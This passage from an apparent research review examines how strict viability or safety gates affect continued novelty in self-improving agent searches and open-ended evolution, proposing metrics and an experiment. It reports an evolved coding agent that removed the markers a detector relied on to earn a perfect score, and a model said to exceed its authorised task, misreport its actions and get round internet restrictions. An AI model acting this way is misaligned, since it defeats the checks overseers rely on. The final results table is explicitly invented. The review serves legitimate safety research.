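Neither of Scrivens's conditions measures novelty. An accepted change counts as a true accept if it is safe, even if it makes the controller worse or repeats an earlier one. Distance between parameters doesn't measure novelty either, since controllers with very different parameters can behave alike.

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes finding acceptable solutions faster from widening what a system can accept. In the experiments, a program repairs small logic circuits by changing their AND, OR and XOR operations until the circuit matches a target. When allowed to edit every operation in an eight-input circuit, the program could reach 2,187 different targets. Trying repairs in a fixed order took 1,094 checks on average. When the program stored the cases that earlier attempts had got wrong and skipped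 repairs that would also fail them, it needed only about 10 checks, but it could still reach only the same 2,187 targets.

Restricting edits to the operations next to the inputs reduced the number of reachable targets to 81. Lu proves that no search method can reach some of the excluded targets under this restriction. In Lu's framework, a system can gain acceptable tasks beyond its old limits only if it changes which solutions the checker accepts or which records it may examine.

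A search behind a fixed safety gate could therefore accept changes faster and faster without producing anything of a new kind. A small set of acceptable designs doesn't show that the search has stalled, because the search may not have reached most of them yet. Telling these cases apart requires counting both the changes accepted and the kinds of candidate the gate can accept.

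## What current self-improving and program-evolving systems require of a candidate

Since 2025, several groups have built searches in which a language model writes altered copies of a program. Most of their rules for keeping a candidate are loose. A candidate has to run and do its basic job, and in some systems it also has to differ from what the search already has.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

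The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named it after the Gödel machine but replaced that machine's proofs with tests. The search starts from one simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This seed has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. The language model never changes, only the code around it. In each iteration, the program takes these steps:

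1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the agents kept so far.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's work on test tasks and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the copy, starting with ten coding tasks. It adds the copy to the archive if the copy runs and can still edit a codebase, and otherwise discards it.

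This rule is close to the natural criterion that Soros and Stanley describe, because the agents write their own offspring, so an agent that can't edit code can't reproduce.

An agent's test score affects only how often it reproduces. If it solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

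A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, their weights are about equal. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of reproducing unless its score is perfect.

The main run used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. It ran for 80 iterations over about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Of the new agents, 51.3% passed the rule, and the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. Random text practically never forms a working coding agent, so the random pass rate must be close to zero, but the search didn't depend on that rate because it started from a working agent.

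### What happens without the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed. They used both SWE-bench and a sample of Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages:

| Version | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the latest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The seed writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
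| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the search kept only the latest working agent. On SWE-bench, 32.5% of new agents still passed, but the score rose by only three points there and not at all on Polyglot. When only the latest working agent is kept, a poor one can replace a better one, and every later agent has to build on the poor one. A search can therefore stall under a loose criterion if it keeps too few of the candidates that pass.

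The pass rate was also 32.5% when the seed wrote every change. In the full system, improved agents wrote the changes, which probably explains why more of the copies worked. The same criterion can become easier to meet during a search that improves whatever produces the offspring. These pass rates seem to come from one run of each version, so chance may account for part of the difference.

A stricter rule requiring each agent to beat its parent would have discarded two ancestors of the main run's best agent, which scored below their parents at iterations 4 and 56. The search would then have had to find another route. The dips may be partly noise, since a score based on 60 tasks is typically off by about six percentage points. But noise is another reason to avoid such a rule, because it would reject about half of the agents that are exactly as good as their parents.

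The best agent appeared after iteration 56, so the search was still making gains in its last 24 iterations. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve. A run of 80 iterations is very short compared with the 350,000 reproductions of a Chromaria run, and a search could easily keep improving for that long and stall later. The benchmark also stays the same, so the score can't rise forever. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, much as POET does with its obstacle courses.

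### Rules in related systems

SICA, another self-improving coding agent from 2025, is stricter. Only the agent that scores best on its benchmarks makes the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of such systems. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a similar rule, which always used the best agent as the parent, finished eight to ten points behind the full system.

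*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. A weak agent can therefore rank highly because of its descendants, which is the reason for keeping stepping stones.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves. The program evaluates each altered agent and then adds it to the archive. An agent that fails an early test on a few tasks can still reproduce, but is less likely to because it scores zero on the remaining tasks.

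This leniency helps when the seed is crude. In one experiment, agents had to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and design rewards for training a simulated robot. The seed scored zero on the papers because its answers weren't in the required format. A criterion that required even one correct prediction would probably have excluded the seed and kept the run from starting. Over five runs of 100 iterations, the best agents reached a median score of 0.71 on papers they had not seen during the search. Their median score on a new robot task was 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the seed.

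Without the archive, the median scores were zero on the papers and 0.116 on the robot task. That version also lacked protection against broken agents, because each new agent replaced its predecessor even when the new one was broken. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive-free version is a cleaner test of the archive because it replaced an agent only with one that worked.

Evolved agents were also better at producing improvements in a new field. On a task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, 50 iterations with the original seed writing every change gave a median improvement of zero. Agents from earlier runs on other tasks produced substantial improvement. Nearly all of the benefit came from their skill at modifying agents rather than at the tasks themselves, so a test of task performance could easily miss the skill that matters most for further search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues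 caution that their results don't establish unbounded improvement, since the language models, tasks and evaluation were all fixed.

### Staged tests in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that solve a stated problem, such as multiplying matrices in fewer steps. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores candidates (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The starting program must be complete, but it can be as basic as one-line functions that return constants. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises users to begin with code that works correctly but needs optimising.

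In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program from the database, and the system runs the result. It can first try a candidate on a small scale to remove faulty programs, then apply increasingly difficult tests. A candidate advances only if its results so far are promising enough. The user decides what counts as promising, so AlphaEvolve has no single pass mark. The user can also have a language model judge a quality that is hard to score, such as simplicity, and discard candidates that lack it.

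Staged testing saves time by running later tests only on candidates that pass the earlier ones. If three tests take 1, 10 and 100 minutes, and a tenth of the candidates that take each test pass it, the average candidate needs three minutes of testing instead of 111. But a candidate that does badly on the easy tests is never run on the harder ones, even if it would have done well on them, so the early tests may remove stepping stones.

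*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a system that evolves code for computing on encrypted data and returns only top-ranked, correct programs to the database. A program that gives wrong results in the tests can't become a parent, however fast it is. This requirement is stricter than running without errors, but it covers only the inputs in the tests.

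Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The researchers think many of the matched results were already the best possible. A search with a stated goal can therefore stop improving because it has reached the best possible result, so it is a poor guide to when an open-ended search would stall.

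AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language models, so its developers consider it feasible to spend about 100 computing hours on each candidate. If one trial takes a tenth of a second, 100 hours is enough for 3.6 million trials. Putting an upper limit of one in a million on the rate of harm takes three million trials without harm. Running that many for each of 5,000 candidates would keep 1,000 processors busy for about 17 days. A search of this kind could therefore test every candidate at the one-in-a-million level, provided that a fast simulator can reveal the harm.

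### Rejecting near-copies in ShinkaEvolve

Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) also requires candidates to be new. It starts several separate populations from the same program. When a language model proposes a change, the system checks that the protected parts of the code are intact. It then converts the editable code into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to the lists for other programs in that population. If any similarity exceeds 0.95, the system can use another language model to judge whether the candidate differs in a meaningful way. The system runs and scores the candidates that pass, and a fixed-size archive favours the best.

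The filter was tested on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Rejecting near-copies gave much better results than accepting everything, and the second opinion from a language model added little. The stricter rule helped, probably because it kept the search from wasting its small budget on duplicates. Like Brant and Stanley's limit on how many robots may use one maze, the filter penalises similarity. But it compares the text of programs, so two that behave identically can both pass if their code looks different enough.

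The choice of parents mattered here too. Always building on the best program worked well at first but soon levelled off, whereas using a mixture of high scorers and programs with few offspring kept producing improvements. Over the 150 generations of the circle-packing run, early gains came quickly, later ones came from more sophisticated techniques, and the final phase mostly refined the best solutions. The search had converged, as its designers intended, since they had given it a fixed goal.

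On ten programming contests, ShinkaEvolve started from strong programs written by another AI system and improved their scores by about 2.3% on average in 50 generations. Its changes often stayed close to the original programs, even though it has a filter against near-copies. Lange and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to its starting point. They also found that its programs had plenty of room for improvement on many of the tasks compared with the best human solutions, so there were probably still better programs to find.

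### Safety outside the acceptance rule

The acceptance rules of these systems test whether a candidate works, scores well or is new, but don't require evidence that it is safe. For safety, Zhang, Hu and colleagues run their agents in a sandbox, isolated from the host computer, with strict time limits and restricted network access. They let the search change only the agents' own code, monitor the changes and record each agent's full ancestry. They report no evidence of harmful behaviour. *Hyperagents* also describes sandboxing and human oversight, and in its main experiments the agents can't control how they are evaluated or how parents are chosen.

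These measures limit what an agent can do while it runs, but an agent with a hidden fault can still reproduce and pass that fault on. Some smaller experiments do use gates that check for harm, such as those of So and colleagues on agents that rewrite their instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues only propose that future versions could include safety in their evaluation, or contain a part that can halt the rest and that the agent can't modify.

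In a small experiment, researchers searched for agents that prevented a fault in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as plain text without running the tool. To detect the fault, they had the agent's code record markers whenever it used a tool, then checked whether the model imitated those markers. After 150 iterations, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2 without tampering with the detector. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, although its instructions told it not to. If only agents with a perfect score had been allowed to reproduce, the search would have kept the agent that disabled the detector and rejected the one that didn't.

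Adding a reliable safety test would also slow the search. Suppose the test passed one in ten of the agents that can still edit code. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pass rate, 80 iterations would add about four agents to the archive instead of 41. Reaching 41 would take about 800 iterations, or 20 weeks and $220,000 at the original speed and price, not counting the cost of the safety test. The archive keeps old agents, so the lineage wouldn't die out, but a team with an ordinary budget might not be able to run the search long enough to get far from the seed agent.

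OpenAI has applied a strict safety standard at a different point, before release. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because of internal test results. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It sometimes exceeded its authorised task without asking, and didn't always report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which she described as particularly high for models that reach users. A developer can set a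 stricter standard for release than for continued internal work, where a model that fails may still help to produce the next. OpenAI has restricted internal work too, pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models after a different model got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Astra case differs from open-ended search because it concerns a decision about one model, not a population that reproduces under a fixed rule.

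### Why successful runs are a weak guide

None of these projects ran the same search at several levels of strictness, as Soros and colleagues did in Chromaria. The projects instead compared runs with and without an archive, with different ways of picking parents, or with a filter on and off. Their results support keeping many candidates that pass, but can't show how strict a rule would have to be to stop the search.

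The published runs are also a biased sample. A developer whose criterion rejects everything will normally loosen it and try again, and has little reason to publish the failure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The final reports may therefore include only the rules that happened to work and omit the stricter or looser ones.

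Most of the results come from the systems' own developers, and outsiders can't always check them. AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source alternative, had to compare its results with the scores Google DeepMind reported. Zhang, Hu and colleagues have promised to publish their code and full records, which would make their work easier to check.

Scores can exaggerate a search's progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent beat the seed by 24 percentage points on the sample of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 on the full benchmark. In that comparison, both agents used OpenAI's o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the seed scored 32.0% and the evolved agent 33.3%, so most of the improvement depended on the model the search had adapted the code for. Results on SWE-bench carried over better, and the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with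 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) warns that benchmark gains alone don't establish that such systems are safe or that they improve outside the tested tasks. Higher scores also don't show that a search is still producing new kinds of agents, since refining one design can raise scores for some time.

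## How to measure the tradeoff between strictness and continued divergence

The Chromaria sweep tested only three thresholds and measured divergence in body colour, which is the trait its criterion restricts. A better experiment would measure the criterion's strictness separately from the supply of new kinds of candidate, and would measure that supply late in the run.

### Measuring strictness

To measure the random pass rate, an experimenter generates candidates the way an unseeded search would and counts how many pass. An estimate that is typically within 10% of the true rate needs about 100 passes, so measuring a rate of one in a million takes about 100 million candidates. If the search has a seed, an upper limit on this rate is usually enough.

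The offspring pass rate takes less work to measure. If one altered copy in ten passes, a sample of 1,000 copies gives an estimate that is typically off by about one percentage point. The copies should come from current parents, and the experimenter should repeat the measurement during the run. It also helps to record how many passing copies belong to a new kind.

False-accept and true-accept rates are harder to measure, because the experimenter has to know which candidates are safe without relying on the test. In a simulator, the experimenter can run a sample of candidates for far longer than the test does and treat the results as the truth. The sample should include candidates from late in the search, which may have adapted to pass the test in ways it doesn't detect. The test has to reject about 3,000 unsafe candidates without a mistake to show that it passes fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

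Nobody knows in advance which safe candidates will become useful stepping stones, so a workable substitute for the true-accept rate is the share of safe, novel candidates that pass the viability criterion.

### Why total coverage isn't enough

Runs should be compared by how many new kinds of candidate appear in the last part of the run, because a run that has stalled can have the same total as one that hasn't. For example, suppose two runs each produce 500 kinds from 100,000 tries. If one finds 490 of them in the first 20,000 tries and the other finds 100 new kinds in every 20,000, only the first has stalled.

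No finite run can prove that a search will produce new kinds forever. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) recommend claiming only that a measure kept rising up to a certain point. They also suggest fitting curves to the data and checking whether the best fit levels off. That is better than judging a graph by eye, but a curve can rise forever and still be nearly flat. If the number of kinds grows as $100\ln t$, each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds about 230 kinds and cuts the rate of discovery to a tenth.

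### Evolutionary activity statistics

The oldest widely used measures count how long inherited things last. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, call these things components. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species, depending on what the researcher wants to study. Each component $i$ has a counter $a_i(t)$ that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If $D(t)$ is the number of components present, the total cumulative activity and the new activity are

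$$A_{\text{cum}}(t)=\sum_i a_i(t) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\ a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t)$$

The second sum includes only components whose counters lie in a narrow band from $a_0$ to $a_1$, where $a_0$ is the lowest value that suggests a component has survived because it is useful. New activity therefore stays above zero only while the counters of new components keep reaching $a_0$.

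To set the band, the researchers run a neutral shadow, a second population that has a birth or death whenever the real one does but chooses at random which individual reproduces or dies. Anything that lasts in the shadow therefore does so by luck. Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes, those with no adaptive activity, bounded activity or unbounded activity. The fossil record fell into the unbounded class, but Echo, a simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, did not.

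A weakness of total activity is that it can grow without limit even when nothing new appears. For example, a population of ten components that never changes adds ten to the total at every step. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) lists a class of "uncreative" systems that behave this way.

### When the measures disagree

De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, found this kind of disagreement in ToLSim, a simulated world where agents move about a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. They followed the first three steps of the test in Channon (2024), *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, where "Type 1" means the continuing production of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. They treated each value of an inherited trait as a component, so "speed = 3" and "speed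 = 4" are different components.

They ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. Total cumulative activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. But new activity was zero most of the time in all 20. When they subtracted the activity of a neutral shadow population, the total and the median both levelled off or fell, and in the typical run they went below zero. Under their formula, a negative figure means the surviving components had spent more time in the shadow population than in the real one. A researcher who looked only at total activity could have called eight of these runs open-ended.

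The result doesn't prove that ToLSim has stalled. De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye, and they point out that individuals or species might pass where genes failed. Their choice of components also excludes new combinations of old traits, so an agent that is the first to combine an existing speed with an existing lifespan adds no component. It also excludes the inherited sensors that determine which prey an agent can detect.

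A measure can also count trivial novelty as continued divergence. Taylor and colleagues report Channon's observation that a system can produce new adaptations endlessly in a trivial way, for example by evolving strings of digits and always favouring the longer one. Channon's own artificial world, Geb, passes the activity tests, but the longer it runs, the harder it is to see what its creatures are doing.

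### The MODES measures

Dolson and colleagues think open-endedness is a matter of degree, so they replaced the classes with four separate measures. They first remove short-lived mutants with a persistence filter, which counts a component only if it still has living descendants $t$ generations later. Let $F$ be the set of components that pass the filter now, $F'$ the set that passed it at the previous check, and $S$ the set of all components that have ever passed it.

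- **Change** is the number of components in $F$ that are not in $F'$.
- **Novelty** is the number in $F$ that are not in $S$.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of informative positions in any one genome, meaning positions where a mutation would lower fitness.
- **Ecology** is the Shannon entropy of the components in $F$, which is high when there are many of them in similar numbers.

Change exceeds novelty when a population returns to components it had before. For example, if the persistent components are A and B, then B and C, then A and B again, change is 1 at both later checks, but novelty is 1 and then 0. When Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 20 binary digits, penalising strings for resembling one another kept change high to the end of the run without raising novelty, presumably because the population was revisiting old strings. In Avida, change and novelty were almost identical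 and both declined slowly.

Ecology can fall while the number of components stays the same. Four equally common components have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them makes up 97% of the population and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits.

Dolson and colleagues warn that stronger selection lets fewer components through the persistence filter, other things being equal. A strict run could therefore score lower on novelty than a loose one even if both produced new kinds at the same rate. The experimenter would have to use the same filter length for every run, then repeat the comparison with a shorter one to see whether the ranking changes.

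Soros used an early version of these measures in her dissertation, which tested her hypothesised conditions in Chromaria. She measured complexity by the size of the networks that generate the creatures, and the colour test doesn't directly restrict that size. A new sweep of thresholds could use the same measure.

### Counting problems created and solved

In searches that evolve problems along with solvers, one can measure divergence by counting the problems. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which improves on an earlier program that evolves obstacle courses, introduced the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents the run had produced so far, and if some agent eventually solved it. The count therefore excludes impossible courses and those that existing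 agents can already manage.

The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Each condition had five runs, and one run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The original POET described a course with a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps. Enhanced POET instead uses a small evolving network that gives the height of the ground at every point. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old description, which they say could not produce any more new courses. Enhanced POET also had a new measure of novelty and stricter rules for moving agents between courses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description. But when they tried each of these changes with the old description, the courses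 were no more diverse or difficult than before, which supports their explanation.

They attribute the later slowdown instead to harder courses, on which agents take longer to reach the score that allows a course to have offspring. A search slowed in this way needs more computing time, but one that has run out of new courses needs a richer way of describing them.

An experimenter can't use ANNECS to compare levels of strictness without an adjustment, because the count depends on POET's bounds on difficulty. Narrower bounds would lower the count even if the search produced the same courses. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to recount every run under the same bounds. The end of the curve may also be too low, because courses created late in a run may not have had time to be solved.

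### Whether the criterion or the representation is to blame

A search that can't represent anything new will stall under any viability criterion. Sharma (2026) argues in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* that this happened in Genesis, a world of agents living among simulated chemicals. Genesis has no fitness score, but it rejects any offspring whose genome takes too much energy to maintain. It adjusts the energy limit to keep viability between 70% and 90%.

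Sharma tested whether agents would become more complex if they could alter their surroundings. In ten runs of 50,000 generations, agents could release a chemical that others sensed. In ten sham runs, they executed the same code and used the same amount of energy, but the program never added the chemical to the world. Complexity didn't grow in either group, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally simple in both. Sharma concludes that changing the environment isn't enough to increase complexity when the genome is written in a fixed alphabet.

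The sham control isolates the effect of the chemical, but it tests neither the alphabet nor the viability criterion. The criterion could plausibly limit the growth that Sharma was looking for, because the main part of a genome's cost grows as its length to the power of 1.5. Quadrupling the length multiplies that part by eight. Strictness evidently affects whether evolutionary activity continues in this system. In an earlier experiment, five of 12 runs failed to sustain it with the adjustable limit, and more than 90% failed without the adjustment.

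Later versions of Genesis provide some evidence that the alphabet limited complexity. Complexity began to rise when Sharma replaced the alphabet with a network that could keep growing and protected new designs from early competition. But this was a preliminary test with four seeds and 5,000 generations, and it made both changes at once. A more direct test capped the networks at 52 nodes. The capped run stagnated at generation 1,200 with three species, while the uncapped run had 12 species and grew to 467 nodes. Sharma used only one random seed for this comparison.

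A cleaner diagnosis would start from the stalled population itself. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying a search partway through and continuing the copies with different random seeds, to see how much depends on chance. The same trick can separate the causes of a stall:

| Change made to copies of the stalled run | If new kinds start appearing again |
|---|---|
| Loosen the criterion only | The criterion was holding the search back |
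| Enlarge the representation only | The representation was, or its new options lead round the criterion |
| Only run it for longer | The search was slow |

If none of these works alone, loosening the criterion and enlarging the representation together may still restart the search.

### Selective discovery

None of these measures counts harm done during the search. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark that does, called selective discovery, but did not run it. In the simple version, a program must find as many novel robot behaviors as it can without ever evaluating one that makes the robot crash into a wall. In a harder version, the program is given two lists of niches, which are categories that candidates can excel in. It must find high-scoring candidates for the desirable niches and never discover one for the undesirable niches.

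A score that combines never crashing with finding new things suits the question of strictness because neither half is useful alone. For example, a program that only re-evaluates its seed never crashes but finds nothing. No finite record can prove that a program will never crash, and Ecoffet and colleagues ask how hard it is to avoid bad regions at a given level of confidence. A single score isn't enough to answer that, but a series of runs at different levels of strictness could be.

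### A proposed experiment

The design proposed here uses simulated robots that drive around an arena with eight coloured zones and obstacles that move between trials. The viability criterion limits how often a robot may hit an obstacle, and the measure of divergence is the order in which the robot visits the zones.

A robot's kind is the sequence of the first six zones it enters. There are 134,456 possible sequences, far more than a run could exhaust. The viability criterion does not depend on this order. Before starting, the experimenter should use hand-written controllers to check that a robot can safely drive a random sample of the sequences, since obstacles may make some impossible. A sequence counts only if the robot repeats it in nine out of ten trials, so that aimless wandering isn't counted as novelty.

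The crash limit has five settings: no limit, one in 10 trials, one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. To pass the four limits, a robot needs 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 trials without a crash, respectively. Every run also requires a robot to visit six zones, which should prevent the decay seen in Chromaria when every creature could reproduce.

Each run starts from one of five hand-written seeds, all of which pass the strictest test. There are four runs per seed at every setting. Each run tests 100,000 altered copies, and parents come from a queue of recent successes, as in Chromaria.

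Each run with a crash limit also has a control run, which ignores crashes and rejects the same share of robots at random. If the real test passed 12% of the last 1,000 robots, the control passes a random 12% of its next 1,000. A strict criterion leaves fewer parents and fewer results whatever it tests for, and the control shows how much of the loss comes from the rejection rate alone. With 20 runs at each of the five settings and 80 controls, the experiment needs 180 runs.

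### How to read the result

These numbers are invented. They show the average number of new kinds per 10,000 robots tested, counting only robots that passed:

| Crash limit | Robots that pass | First fifth of run | Last fifth of run | Last fifth, random filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 400 | 300 | – |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 250 | 200 | 190 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 130 | 95 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 50 | 3 | 42 |
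| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 12 | 0 | 18 |

Down to a limit of one in 100, the criterion reduces novelty considerably, but no more than random rejection does. Search in these runs is slower but has not stalled, and a larger budget would make up the difference. At one in 1,000, the rate falls from 50 to 3 during the run, while the control's rate is still 42 at the end. Search therefore starts to stall somewhere between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and the next runs should use limits in that range to show whether the drop is gradual or sudden.

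As in Chromaria, the pass rate gives no warning: 12% of robots still pass in the stalled runs.

An average of 3 discoveries per run could mean that all 20 runs have slowed to about 3 each, or that 19 have stopped and one is still making 60. The experimenter should therefore also report how many runs stalled, using a rule fixed beforehand, such as a late discovery rate below a tenth of the early rate. If the runs that continue all share a seed, whether search stalls depends on the seed as well as the criterion.

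The rejected robots show what is blocking the search. Suppose that, in the last fifth of the runs at one in 1,000, 280 of every 10,000 robots follow a sequence that no passing robot has yet shown. If the test treated new and familiar kinds alike, about 34 of them would pass. Only 3 do, so the criterion passes new kinds far less often than familiar ones. If only a few robots had followed a new sequence, the problem would be the representation or the mutations.

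Stricter limits require more trials to produce the same number of passing robots. At the strictest limit, 5,000 robots pass in 150 million trials, while at the loosest, 60,000 pass in 1.8 million. The experimenter should also draw the curve with equal numbers of trials, to show how strictness affects divergence when computing time is fixed.

A further comparison would show whether the search stalled because it couldn't reach safe robots or because the test rejected them. The test allows no crashes, so it fails most robots that are only twice as safe as required. The experimenter could continue copies of the stalled runs with a gate that estimates each robot's crash rate from 300,000 trials and passes every robot whose estimate is below the limit. If new kinds begin to appear again, the search could reach safe robots but the original test was rejecting them. If not, better checking won't help,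 because safe designs are too rare or too scattered for the search to reach.
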